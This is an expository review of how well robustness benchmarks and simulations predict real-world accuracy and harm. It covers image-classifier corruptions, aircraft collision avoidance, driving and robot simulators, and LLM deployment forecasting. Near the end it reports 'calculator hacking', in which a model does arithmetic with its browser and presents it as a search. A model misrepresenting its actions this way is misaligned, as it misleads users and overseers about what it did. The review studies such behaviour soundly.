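The input models that analysts can write down mostly edit an existing image, for example by adding noise or rotating it a few degrees. New photographs also differ from test photographs in their subjects, viewpoints, cameras and collection methods. Researchers call a difference that involves no editing a natural shift. No formula describes it, so analysts can't simply add it to a set of input models. They hope that networks that do well on edited images also do well on natural ones.

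*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test with edited images. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects, at five severities each. A network's average error rate on ImageNet-C is a violation probability. The input model draws a test photograph and one of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity at random, and the property is "the label is correct". Unlike PRBench's score, this error rate counts images that the network got wrong before the corruption.

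### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large comparison, with 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Its natural test sets include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects photographed in a variety of scenes) and frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

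A network that is more accurate in general will tend to do better on every test set, edited or not. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of network f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that networks with ordinary training typically reach when their standard accuracy is x. They estimate β by fitting a line to such networks, after rescaling the accuracies.

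A technique could raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so they also define relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the network trained with the technique and f is the same network trained without it.

The accuracies in this example are theirs, and the values of β are invented:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
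| Drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| β, the expected shifted accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Effective robustness | +5 points | −4 points |

Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. But B makes slightly fewer mistakes on the shifted images, so someone who expects such images should still choose B. Effective robustness instead helps show whether a robustness test adds information beyond standard accuracy, which a buyer usually knows already.

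### What the first large test found

For networks with ordinary training, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The fitted line accounted for nearly all of the variation on ImageNetV2, 95% on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on YTBB-Robust.

Effective robustness on edited images was a much weaker guide to effective robustness on natural ones. The table gives the Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

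| Natural test set | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The figures for ImageNetV2 are low partly because there was little effective robustness to predict. Even the main outliers among accurate networks, which had trained on far more data, gained only one or two points of it. The correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 for video frames are more encouraging, but to use them an analyst would need to know in advance that the deployment images resembled video frames and not ObjectNet.

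Brightness changes and Gaussian blur each correlated more strongly with results on the natural test sets than the average of all corruptions did. But training on brightness changes or blur did not produce substantial effective robustness on those test sets. So a corruption that helps compare existing networks may be a poor training target, and it could lose its predictive value once developers train on it.

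Adversarially trained networks were an exception on consecutive video frames. Taori and colleagues counted a network as wrong if it misclassified a labelled frame or any of up to 20 neighbouring frames that people found similar to it. This test is a natural-image counterpart of adversarial robustness, since both measure worst-case performance over similar images. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

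The adversarially trained networks were still less accurate than their standard counterparts. Among the ResNet-50 variants, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The average gain from steadiness was 4.3 points for these variants, compared with 6.7 for all the adversarially trained networks. The −8.5 and 4.3 figures together imply that lower accuracy on single frames lowered the variants' scores by about 13 points, and greater steadiness recovered about four. A buyer who ranked the networks by steadiness would have chosen ones that made more mistakes on the same videos.

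### Do better-chosen corruptions predict better?

One reply to Taori and colleagues was that robustness to artificial corruptions predicts accuracy on natural images when the corruptions resemble the natural problem. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) tested this on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, including larger networks and more varied data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). This is good evidence about blur, but not about all natural images. Pretraining helped on both ImageNet-C and the blurry photographs, but not on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

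Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked which selection of synthetic corruptions best predicts robustness to natural shifts. They measured the overlap between each pair of 40 corruptions by training a network on each corruption and testing it on the other. They then grouped the corruptions into six categories by their patterns of overlap. Five categories correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and color distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

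To check the categories, they measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each corruption. Losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. A network's resistance to one kind of blur therefore predicts its resistance to another fairly well, but its resistance to a change of color very poorly.

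Laugros and colleagues next drew 1,000 random selections of each of several types, and compared the average loss under each selection with the loss on five natural test sets:

| Corruptions in the selection | Categories covered | Average correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Selections of corruptions that cover more categories predict accuracy on natural images better than narrower selections of the same size, and larger selections predict it better still. When some categories supplied far more of the 12 corruptions than others, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, a related benchmark of gradually changing images, have average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70.

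These gains are consistent but modest, and the choice of natural test set matters more. Correlations for individual natural test sets range from 0.44 for ImageNet-R to 0.92 for ImageNetV2, both with the same existing benchmark. With only 21 networks, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.87.

Violation probabilities are usually computed over pixel noise, which falls into only one of the six categories. This evidence suggests that testing more kinds of noise would help predict accuracy on natural images much less than adding a few blurs, lighting changes and rotations.

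### Why the two studies report such different correlations

Laugros and colleagues found much higher correlations than Taori and colleagues, largely because they used a different measure. They compared the drop in accuracy, acc₁ − acc₂, on corrupted images with the drop on natural ones. Both drops include standard accuracy, which raises the correlation. If standard, corrupted and natural accuracy were uncorrelated across networks and had equal variance, the two drops would still have a correlation of 0.5.

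The problem would be small if all 21 networks had similar standard accuracy. Laugros and colleagues say they checked this, but their set ranges from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101, whose ImageNet accuracies usually differ by about ten points. Their comparison between selections of corruptions is more reliable than the correlations themselves, because the shared term affects every selection.

The choice of robustness measure can reverse the direction of a result. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained image networks to copy another network's attention maps, which record the parts of an image that network uses. Ponnock measures robustness as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, and this ratio rose with training time, with a correlation of 0.978 over 15 runs. Robustness as Taori and colleagues define it fell with training time.

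### Newer models and newer corruptions

Two recent studies compare simulated bad weather with real bad weather on the road. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Average scores under 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in overall, though not for every condition:

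| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption named after a condition is not necessarily the best test for it. The study also compares raw scores, and a network that labels clear scenes well tends to do well on both kinds of bad weather, which may largely explain the correlation of 0.759.

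He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE-Bench*, provide data that allow a rough check. They gave 23 current models that answer questions about videos two sets of clips. One set contains everyday and driving scenes with artificial corruptions, and the other contains driving scenes filmed at night or in real rain, snow or fog. They also report how much accuracy each model lost to the artificial corruptions, from which its accuracy on the clean clips follows. Spearman correlations with the ranking on real bad weather can be calculated from their tables:

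| Ranking of the 23 models by | Correlation with ranking on real bad weather |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all corrupted clips | 0.85 |
| Accuracy on corrupted driving clips only | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on the clean versions of all clips | 0.87 |
| Corrupted accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 0.79 |

The corrupted clips predict the real ranking well, but no better than the clean ones. With 23 models, differences this small could be due to chance, and the corrupted clips might predict better in a larger comparison. Still, the result fits what Taori and colleagues found with much older networks, where most of the predictive power came from general accuracy.

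Large reversals also remain among models with similar scores. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) beats Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion) by 3.4 to 7.0 points in each of the four artificial driving conditions, but trails it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in each of the real ones. As He and colleagues note, the two sets differ in their scenes and questions as well as in the realism of the weather.

Training a model on artificial corruptions makes its score on them harder to interpret. He et al. trained several versions of one model on the artificial set. Two of them scored almost the same on held-out corrupted clips, 87.4% and 87.3%, but 75.0% and 81.8% on real bad weather. The model had scored 76.7% there before this training, so one version improved by about five points while the other got slightly worse.

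Training data may also include the test corruptions by accident. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections gathered from the web already contain blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They argue that modern networks' high scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity more than a general ability to handle new conditions. Their six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, spread the scores of 58 networks much more widely than ImageNet-C does. But if the deployment images are blurry, familiarity with blur is as useful to a buyer as general robustness. Scores on the new distortions may indicate how well a network handles unexpected conditions, but their wider spread does not show that the ranking predicts accuracy on natural images.

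Rankings still depend on the input model when the images are more realistic. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change, such as snow or a painted style, in gradual steps. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on both the kind of change and its strength. For instance, one standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the models it was compared with under a mild painting style, but more under a strong one. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, likewise found little redundancy among its corruptions, since only one of 253 pairs ranked the networks' losses with a correlation above 0.90.

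Artificial corruptions can be more useful for finding a network's weak points than for comparing it with other networks. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 classifiers on images rephotographed from a screen or a print. The screen photographs come from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), which varied the lighting and camera settings. For each network, Wei and colleagues ranked the images it classified correctly by the probability it gave the right answer under 18 artificial conditions. The 20% with the lowest probability contained 67% of the network's failures on mild screen photographs and 45% on mild prints. When the images were ranked by the network's confidence on the clean image instead, the corresponding figures were 58% and 36%.

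The artificial conditions therefore provide information about real failures that clean images do not, at least within one network. But on the most degraded prints, the ranking was barely better than chance. When Wei and colleagues used such paired results to predict the performance of whole networks, the benefit depended on what they predicted and what they compared it with.

### What follows for a violation probability

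These studies give only indirect evidence about whether the violation probability predicts accuracy on natural images. Most of them measure accuracy under visible corruption, where failures are common. None tests whether a network that fails on one noisy copy in a million makes fewer mistakes on natural images than one that fails on ten in a million. Robustness carries over to natural images only weakly when failures are frequent, so there is little reason to assume that such small differences carry over.

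Robustness measurements usually leave out images that the network already gets wrong. This probably weakens the link further, because standard accuracy is the best predictor of natural accuracy in these data. The closest equivalent in *GRAPE-Bench*, the share of clean accuracy that remains after corruption, had the lowest of the four correlations. A violation probability is more likely to help in choosing between networks with similar standard accuracy, and only if its perturbations resemble a problem that the network will actually encounter, as artificial blur resembles real blur.

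Even if we could predict accuracy on natural images perfectly, we still would not know which network does less harm. He et al. wrote three questions of increasing difficulty for each driving video and had the model Claude Opus 5.5 rate each question's relevance to safety from 0 to 100. The easiest questions, such as whether the car stopped for a red light, averaged 73.0, and the hardest averaged 51.5. In real bad weather, Kimi K3 is more accurate than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next overall (85.4% versus 83.2%) but less accurate on the easiest questions (86.7% versus 89.5%).

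## When does a network's error become harm?

A model that gets more driving questions right overall but more of the safety-relevant ones wrong is more dangerous only if its wrong answers lead to damage. Practical harm, the expected damage from using a network, is a sum over kinds of situation k:

H = Σ e_k × f_k × c_k × s_k

- Exposure (e) is how often the situation arises.
- Failure given exposure (f) is the chance that the network fails in it.
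- Consequence given failure (c) is the chance that a failure leads to a damaging event.
- Severity (s) is the average damage from such an event.

The violation probability covers at most the first two factors, and it uses the input model as a stand-in for exposure. An analyst has to multiply the four factors within each kind of situation before adding the results across situations, because an average failure rate doesn't show whether the failures happen where they do the most harm.

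### Pedestrians and parked cars

Suppose two networks detect obstacles for a delivery vehicle. All the numbers here are invented and cover 10,000 km of driving.

| | Pedestrians | Parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| A misses | 1% (20) | 0.1% (20) |
| B misses | 0.2% (4) | 0.5% (100) |
| Chance that a miss ends in a collision | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average damage per collision | $1,000,000 | $3,000 |
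| Expected damage from A | $20,000 | $600 |
| Expected damage from B | $4,000 | $3,000 |

A misses 40 of the 22,000 obstacles and B misses 104, so A has less than half the violation probability. But A's expected damage is $20,600, while B's is only $7,000.

Counting collisions instead of misses would not correct the ranking. A would still look safer, because it causes 0.22 collisions on average and B causes about 1.0. B ranks as safer only when collisions are weighted by severity, and only if hitting a pedestrian does more than 50 times as much damage as hitting a parked car.

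Webb and colleagues suggested weighting violations by the damage they cause. This would correct the ranking here if each missed pedestrian counted as much as about 33 missed cars. Setting those weights requires knowing c and s for both pedestrians and cars, and most benchmarks include neither.

### Weighting a benchmark by real use

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, many of them for language models, and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions.

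Their first remedy is to bring in exposure:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Yu and colleagues take refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. For the model Claude 3 Haiku, this gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
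|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for hate and for sexual content differ by less than 15 percentage points, but the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of almost 170.

Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This must be true within one category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the order can change when the categories are added together. Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests and Llama 3 8B refuses 82.9% when these four categories are weighted equally. With real-world weights, Opus fails to refuse about 20 requests per 1,000 queries and Llama about 14, because Llama refuses more of the sexual content that makes up 86% of these requests.

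Such reversals are uncommon in the data. Across all 20 models, the rankings with equal and with real-world weights have a Spearman correlation of about 0.98. Models that refuse more in one category tend to refuse more in the others, so the weights matter little for choosing a model, though they matter much more for deciding which failures to fix first.

Prevalence also doesn't measure severity. If a harmful answer about self-harm does more than about 160 times as much damage as one in the other categories, Opus does less harm than Llama after all.

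Yu and colleagues' second remedy adds the missing factors. They write expected harm as benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity, where "prevalence" also includes the chance that a failure has consequences. Their worked case estimates what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users:

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 10 queries per user per day |
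| Relevant attempts | 1% | share of WildChat queries that try to get round a model's safeguards |
| Failure given an attempt | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmark HarmBench |
| Lawsuit given a failure | 0.2% | 3,944 US copyright suits a year, against about 2 million takedown notices |
| Loss per lawsuit | $31,591 | typical US award, 2011–2020 |

Multiplying the factors gives about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor and report about $10,000, which they present as an illustration of the method. They had no figure for the share of these attempts that concern copyright, so they counted all of them.

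The last factor, the typical award, is probably too low. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to rare, very large awards, but an expected loss should be calculated from the ordinary average. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the spread that Yu and colleagues report makes the ordinary average about 13 times higher, which raises the annual liability to about $180,000.

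When two models would serve the same users and only one kind of harm is at stake, they differ only in failure rate, so none of this affects the choice between them.

Counting exposure can mislead someone choosing between networks. Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from poor chatbot responses to US teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. Both gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 give below-standard responses 12.5% of the time, but the total for gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times higher, mainly because ChatGPT has an estimated 59% of these users and Claude 3%. Divided by platform share, gpt-5.6-sol's figure is roughly 30% lower than claude-sonnet-5's. A public-health agency would want the total, but a school choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

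### How the rest of the system absorbs or amplifies errors

The chance that a failure has consequences depends partly on how failures cluster. Suppose a vehicle needs to detect an obstacle in at least one of five video frames to brake in time. Network A has an independent 10% chance of missing the obstacle in each frame. Network B misses the same 10% of obstacles in every frame and always detects the rest. Both have a violation probability of 10% per frame, but A misses all five frames for only one obstacle in 100,000, so the vehicle still brakes in time despite nearly all of A's errors. B misses all five frames for one obstacle in ten, and all of its errors occur in cases where the vehicle brakes too late.

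A system can also amplify errors through feedback. A small steering error moves the car, which changes the next image. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the network receives views that its training data hardly covered, and further errors become more likely. The distribution of inputs therefore depends on the network as well as the road. Two networks driving the same route will receive different inputs, so no single distribution describes the inputs of both.

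Harm also depends on how people respond to the system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which the pilots of one aircraft followed air traffic control instructions that conflicted with the advisory from their collision-avoidance system. The review also warns that unnecessary alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system, so false alarms may reduce the benefit of correct ones.

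Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) tested these effects directly in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*. They simulated an aircraft with a network that detects other aircraft in camera images and a controller that uses the detections to make the aircraft climb or descend. For each state of an encounter, they calculated how much a missed detection raises the expected danger. A miss matters most when there is just enough time to escape, and hardly at all when a collision is already unavoidable. They then trained a network with extra images from the dangerous states and a penalty for dangerous misses.

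| | Share of detections that are real aircraft | Share of aircraft detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 38% |
| Training on danger | 79% | 39% |

The two networks perform almost equally well on a test set with aircraft placed uniformly in view, but the second had 37% fewer near collisions in 1,000 simulated encounters. A violation probability based on that test set would not have shown this difference.

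The outcome measured is a near collision in a simple simulation. Both aircraft fly straight and nearly head-on until the controller intervenes, and every encounter ends in a near collision if it does nothing. Corso and colleagues also treat false alarms as irrelevant to collision risk, which is reasonable if the aircraft always obeys the controller but less so if a tired pilot is flying it.

### Do ACAS Xu's errors lead to near collisions?

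The ACAS Xu networks are a good test case because researchers have studied both their outputs for single inputs and the flights that result. The harm researchers usually measure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the system's lookup table with neural networks. Their first network gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states, which are violations if the property is agreement with the table. But in 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 127 near collisions per million, compared with 155 for the table. Julian and colleagues explain that the network fills the gaps between the table's entries more smoothly, so some of its departures from the table were improvements.

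They then switched to 45 small networks, which run much faster, and compared three versions with an updated table in 10 million encounters:

| System | Near collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Updated table | 147 |
| Small networks, first version | 185 |
| Small networks, second version | 156 |
| Small networks, final version | 145 |

The first version is clearly worse than the table. The final version and the table are too close to rank, since each had roughly 1,460 near collisions and they differed by about 20.

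Simulations like these can miss rare dangers. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore tried to prove, by working backwards, that the networks never allow a near collision. To make the task as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

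1. Divide all near-collision states into small cells, about 1.3 million in the first attempt.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, headings and speeds to a grid and run the networks on each grid point, keeping only the points where they would have given the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to count as the start of an encounter.
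5. If a path reaches a starting point, replay it without rounding. If it turns out to be safe, use a finer grid.

The search usually found a real near collision within a minute. In one case, an aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder coming from behind, and the networks turn it back into that path. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the system safe when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system. According to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), other researchers had proved that a network in a related system, which gives vertical advisories, is safe in some special cases and unsafe in others.

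These near collisions show that the system can fail under ideal conditions, but not that violations of the ten properties cause the failures. Bak and Tran do not check the advisories along the near-collision paths against those properties, and Katz and colleagues had already found one property whose violations were acceptable in practice. The violations and the dangerous advisories may overlap a great deal or hardly at all. Checking every step of the paths against the properties would be an easy way to find out.

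### Encounter models

The rate of near collisions depends heavily on which encounters the analyst simulates. Bak and Tran also drew encounters uniformly from the system's whole operating range. They found about 11 near collisions per million encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but about 0.05 per million, over 200 times fewer, when the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically.

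Aviation has long addressed this problem with the encounter model, a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft come close to each other. It serves as an input model for whole encounters. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) stresses that safety simulations rely on models that accurately reflect how aircraft meet at close range. The models that preceded ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of such a model generates starting positions and speeds, and another generates the changes from moment to moment. Both preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

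Analysts run the same encounters with and without the collision-avoidance system and compute

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it).

Lower values are better. The International Civil Aviation Organization's targets for such systems are 0.18 when the other aircraft has no system of its own and 0.04 when it has one.

*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) splits the risk ratio into unresolved near collisions, which would have happened anyway, and induced ones, which the avoidance manoeuvre creates. A system that prevents 90 of 100 near collisions and creates five new ones has a risk ratio of 0.15, of which 0.05 is induced. A near collision caused by the aircraft that turned back into an intruder's path would count as induced.

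A near collision is still a proxy for harm. According to the 2025 review, the chance that a near collision is an actual collision is below 10%. This chance cancels out when ranking two systems only if it is the same for both, which is doubtful if one system's near collisions are mostly at 450 feet and the other's are mostly at 50 feet.

Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, tested the same three avoidance methods on different sets of encounters. The methods were changing speed, turning left or right, and climbing or descending. In encounters based on the radar data, changing speed had a risk ratio at least six times as high as either of the others. For an aircraft that starts out hovering, the risk ratios were 0.209 for changing speed, 0.172 for turning and 0.028 for climbing or descending. The ratio for changing speed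 was only about 1.2 times the ratio for turning in this case, because a hovering aircraft has to gain speed before a turn has any effect.

The speed method came last both times, even though the encounters changed greatly. This is mildly reassuring, but the methods differ far more than two similar networks would. The study also compares different kinds of flight and does not test how much an error within one encounter model would matter.

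### Offline error and driving quality

For driving networks, the cheap test is "offline". The researcher shows the network recorded images and compares its steering with that of an expert driver. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared such scores with actual driving in a simulator. They trained 45 models, saved each at several points during training, and let every saved version attempt 25 trips through a town with other traffic. The table shows how strongly each offline score correlated with the share of trips completed in a town and weather that the models had not seen in training (signs ignored):

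| Offline score | Test images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared steering error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Average squared steering error | Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Average squared steering error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Average absolute steering error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

The analysis excluded the worse half of the models on each offline score. This tends to lower a correlation, but it matches the choice facing a buyer who has already rejected the poor candidates.

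Better test images improved the prediction more than better formulas did. The side cameras and steering disturbances supply views from off the expert's path, which a network receives as soon as it makes a mistake. Giving errors more weight at high speed, or adding them up over several moments, did not help further.

Two of the models had similar offline errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first made a large, brief steering error in a turn, which barely affected its average error over thousands of images.

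Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether the offline scores could be used to choose the model that drives best. In 12 comparisons, each among two to four models, the model with the lowest squared error was the best one six times. Picking at random would have found the best model about five times. Picking by error relative to the size of the correct steering angle found it ten times, although they chose that score from several after seeing how well each correlated with driving.

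Codevilla and colleagues mainly measured task success in simulation. They also recorded the distance driven between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement, which is a closer measure of harm than task success. This distance correlated at 0.77 with trips completed but only 0.44 with the average share of the route covered. A network can therefore get far along its routes and still break the rules often.

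Seven years later, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still says it is unclear whether offline tests adequately reflect driving on the road. It also says earlier work rarely went beyond simple settings, and it proposes a new offline score that doesn't need a detailed model of the surrounding traffic.

### Simulated and real robots

The driving results come from a simulator, and simulated rankings may not hold on physical machines. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) tested this for robots that navigate to a given point by running the same control programs in simulation and on physical robots. With the first simulator settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Tuning the settings raised it to 0.844.

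That is strong evidence that a poor simulator can be repaired. But the researchers tuned the settings to maximize this correlation, so it may well be lower for control programs they didn't use for tuning.

Results from some newer simulators agree closely with real results. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four control programs on three tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between its simulated results and 752 real attempts to pick up objects. For opening and closing things, the correlations are also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real attempts.

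High correlations can hide wrong rankings when researchers pool several tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 pairs of method and task, since four methods per task are too few for a stable rank correlation. The difficulty is real, but pooling also rewards a simulator for knowing which tasks are hard. Here is an invented example:

| | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, program A | 90% | 80% |
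| Easy task, program B | 80% | 90% |
| Hard task, program A | 20% | 10% |
| Hard task, program B | 10% | 20% |

The pooled correlation is 0.96, although the simulator picks the wrong program on both tasks. *MolmoSpaces* avoids this problem by analysing each task separately.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a different measure, the mean maximum rank violation. This is the largest gap in real performance between a program and any rival that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, averaged over all programs. A swap between two nearly equal programs therefore adds little to the score, which is sensible because such swaps are often due to chance.

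For a buyer who will deploy only one network, the extra harm from choosing the top-ranked one is a more useful number than the mean maximum rank violation. The invented networks A, B, C and D do $30, $10, $40 and $90 of harm per 1,000 uses. If a score swaps A and B, the mean maximum rank violation is $10, and a buyer who picks the top network gets A instead of B, which does $20 more harm. If the score swaps C and D instead, the measure rises to $25, but the buyer still picks B and does no extra harm.

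These robot comparisons measure task success, which is a less direct indicator of harm than near collisions are. A success rate counts a robot that stops short of a glass the same as one that knocks it onto someone's foot, because both failed to pick it up.

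## Have predicted failure rates matched failure rates after release?

The driving and robot studies end in a simulator or a laboratory. Chatbot developers can go further by counting the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations before and after a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports such a test at OpenAI. The researchers forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with how often the models did so in use.

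### How deployment simulation works

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has four steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model, the grader, check every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or made-up tool results. The share of replies it flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
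4. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

Each forecast is a violation probability, where a violation is a reply that the grader flags. The input model is the stream of recent conversations, which serves as an operational profile, so nobody has to estimate one. These conversations still differ from those the new model will have in deployment, because they contain the old model's replies and users may ask the new model for different things.

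The data cover about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They come from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues forecast three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), each from conversations with the preceding model.

They made the first two sets of forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later, when the model was already in use. Some of the final forecasts therefore came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after they registered the new forecasts.

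### How close were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the pooled robot tasks, much of this correlation arises because some categories are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecasts and outcomes. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue gives 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both forecasts. The registered test found no evidence that the simulation beat this no-change forecast (p = 0.66).

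The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real failure rates, but in the worst categories the simulated rates were far off. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Recent conversations therefore seem to be a good approximation of what users will send a chatbot released a few months later. Reproducing the software around the model was harder. They suspect that most of the error came from generating replies with a different set-up from ChatGPT's, a difference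 they have since fixed.

### Did the forecasts rank successive models correctly?

Predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common amounts to ranking the new model against the one it replaces. A no-change forecast cannot provide this ranking because it always predicts a tie.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. Those percentages come from 13 cases:

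| Category | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
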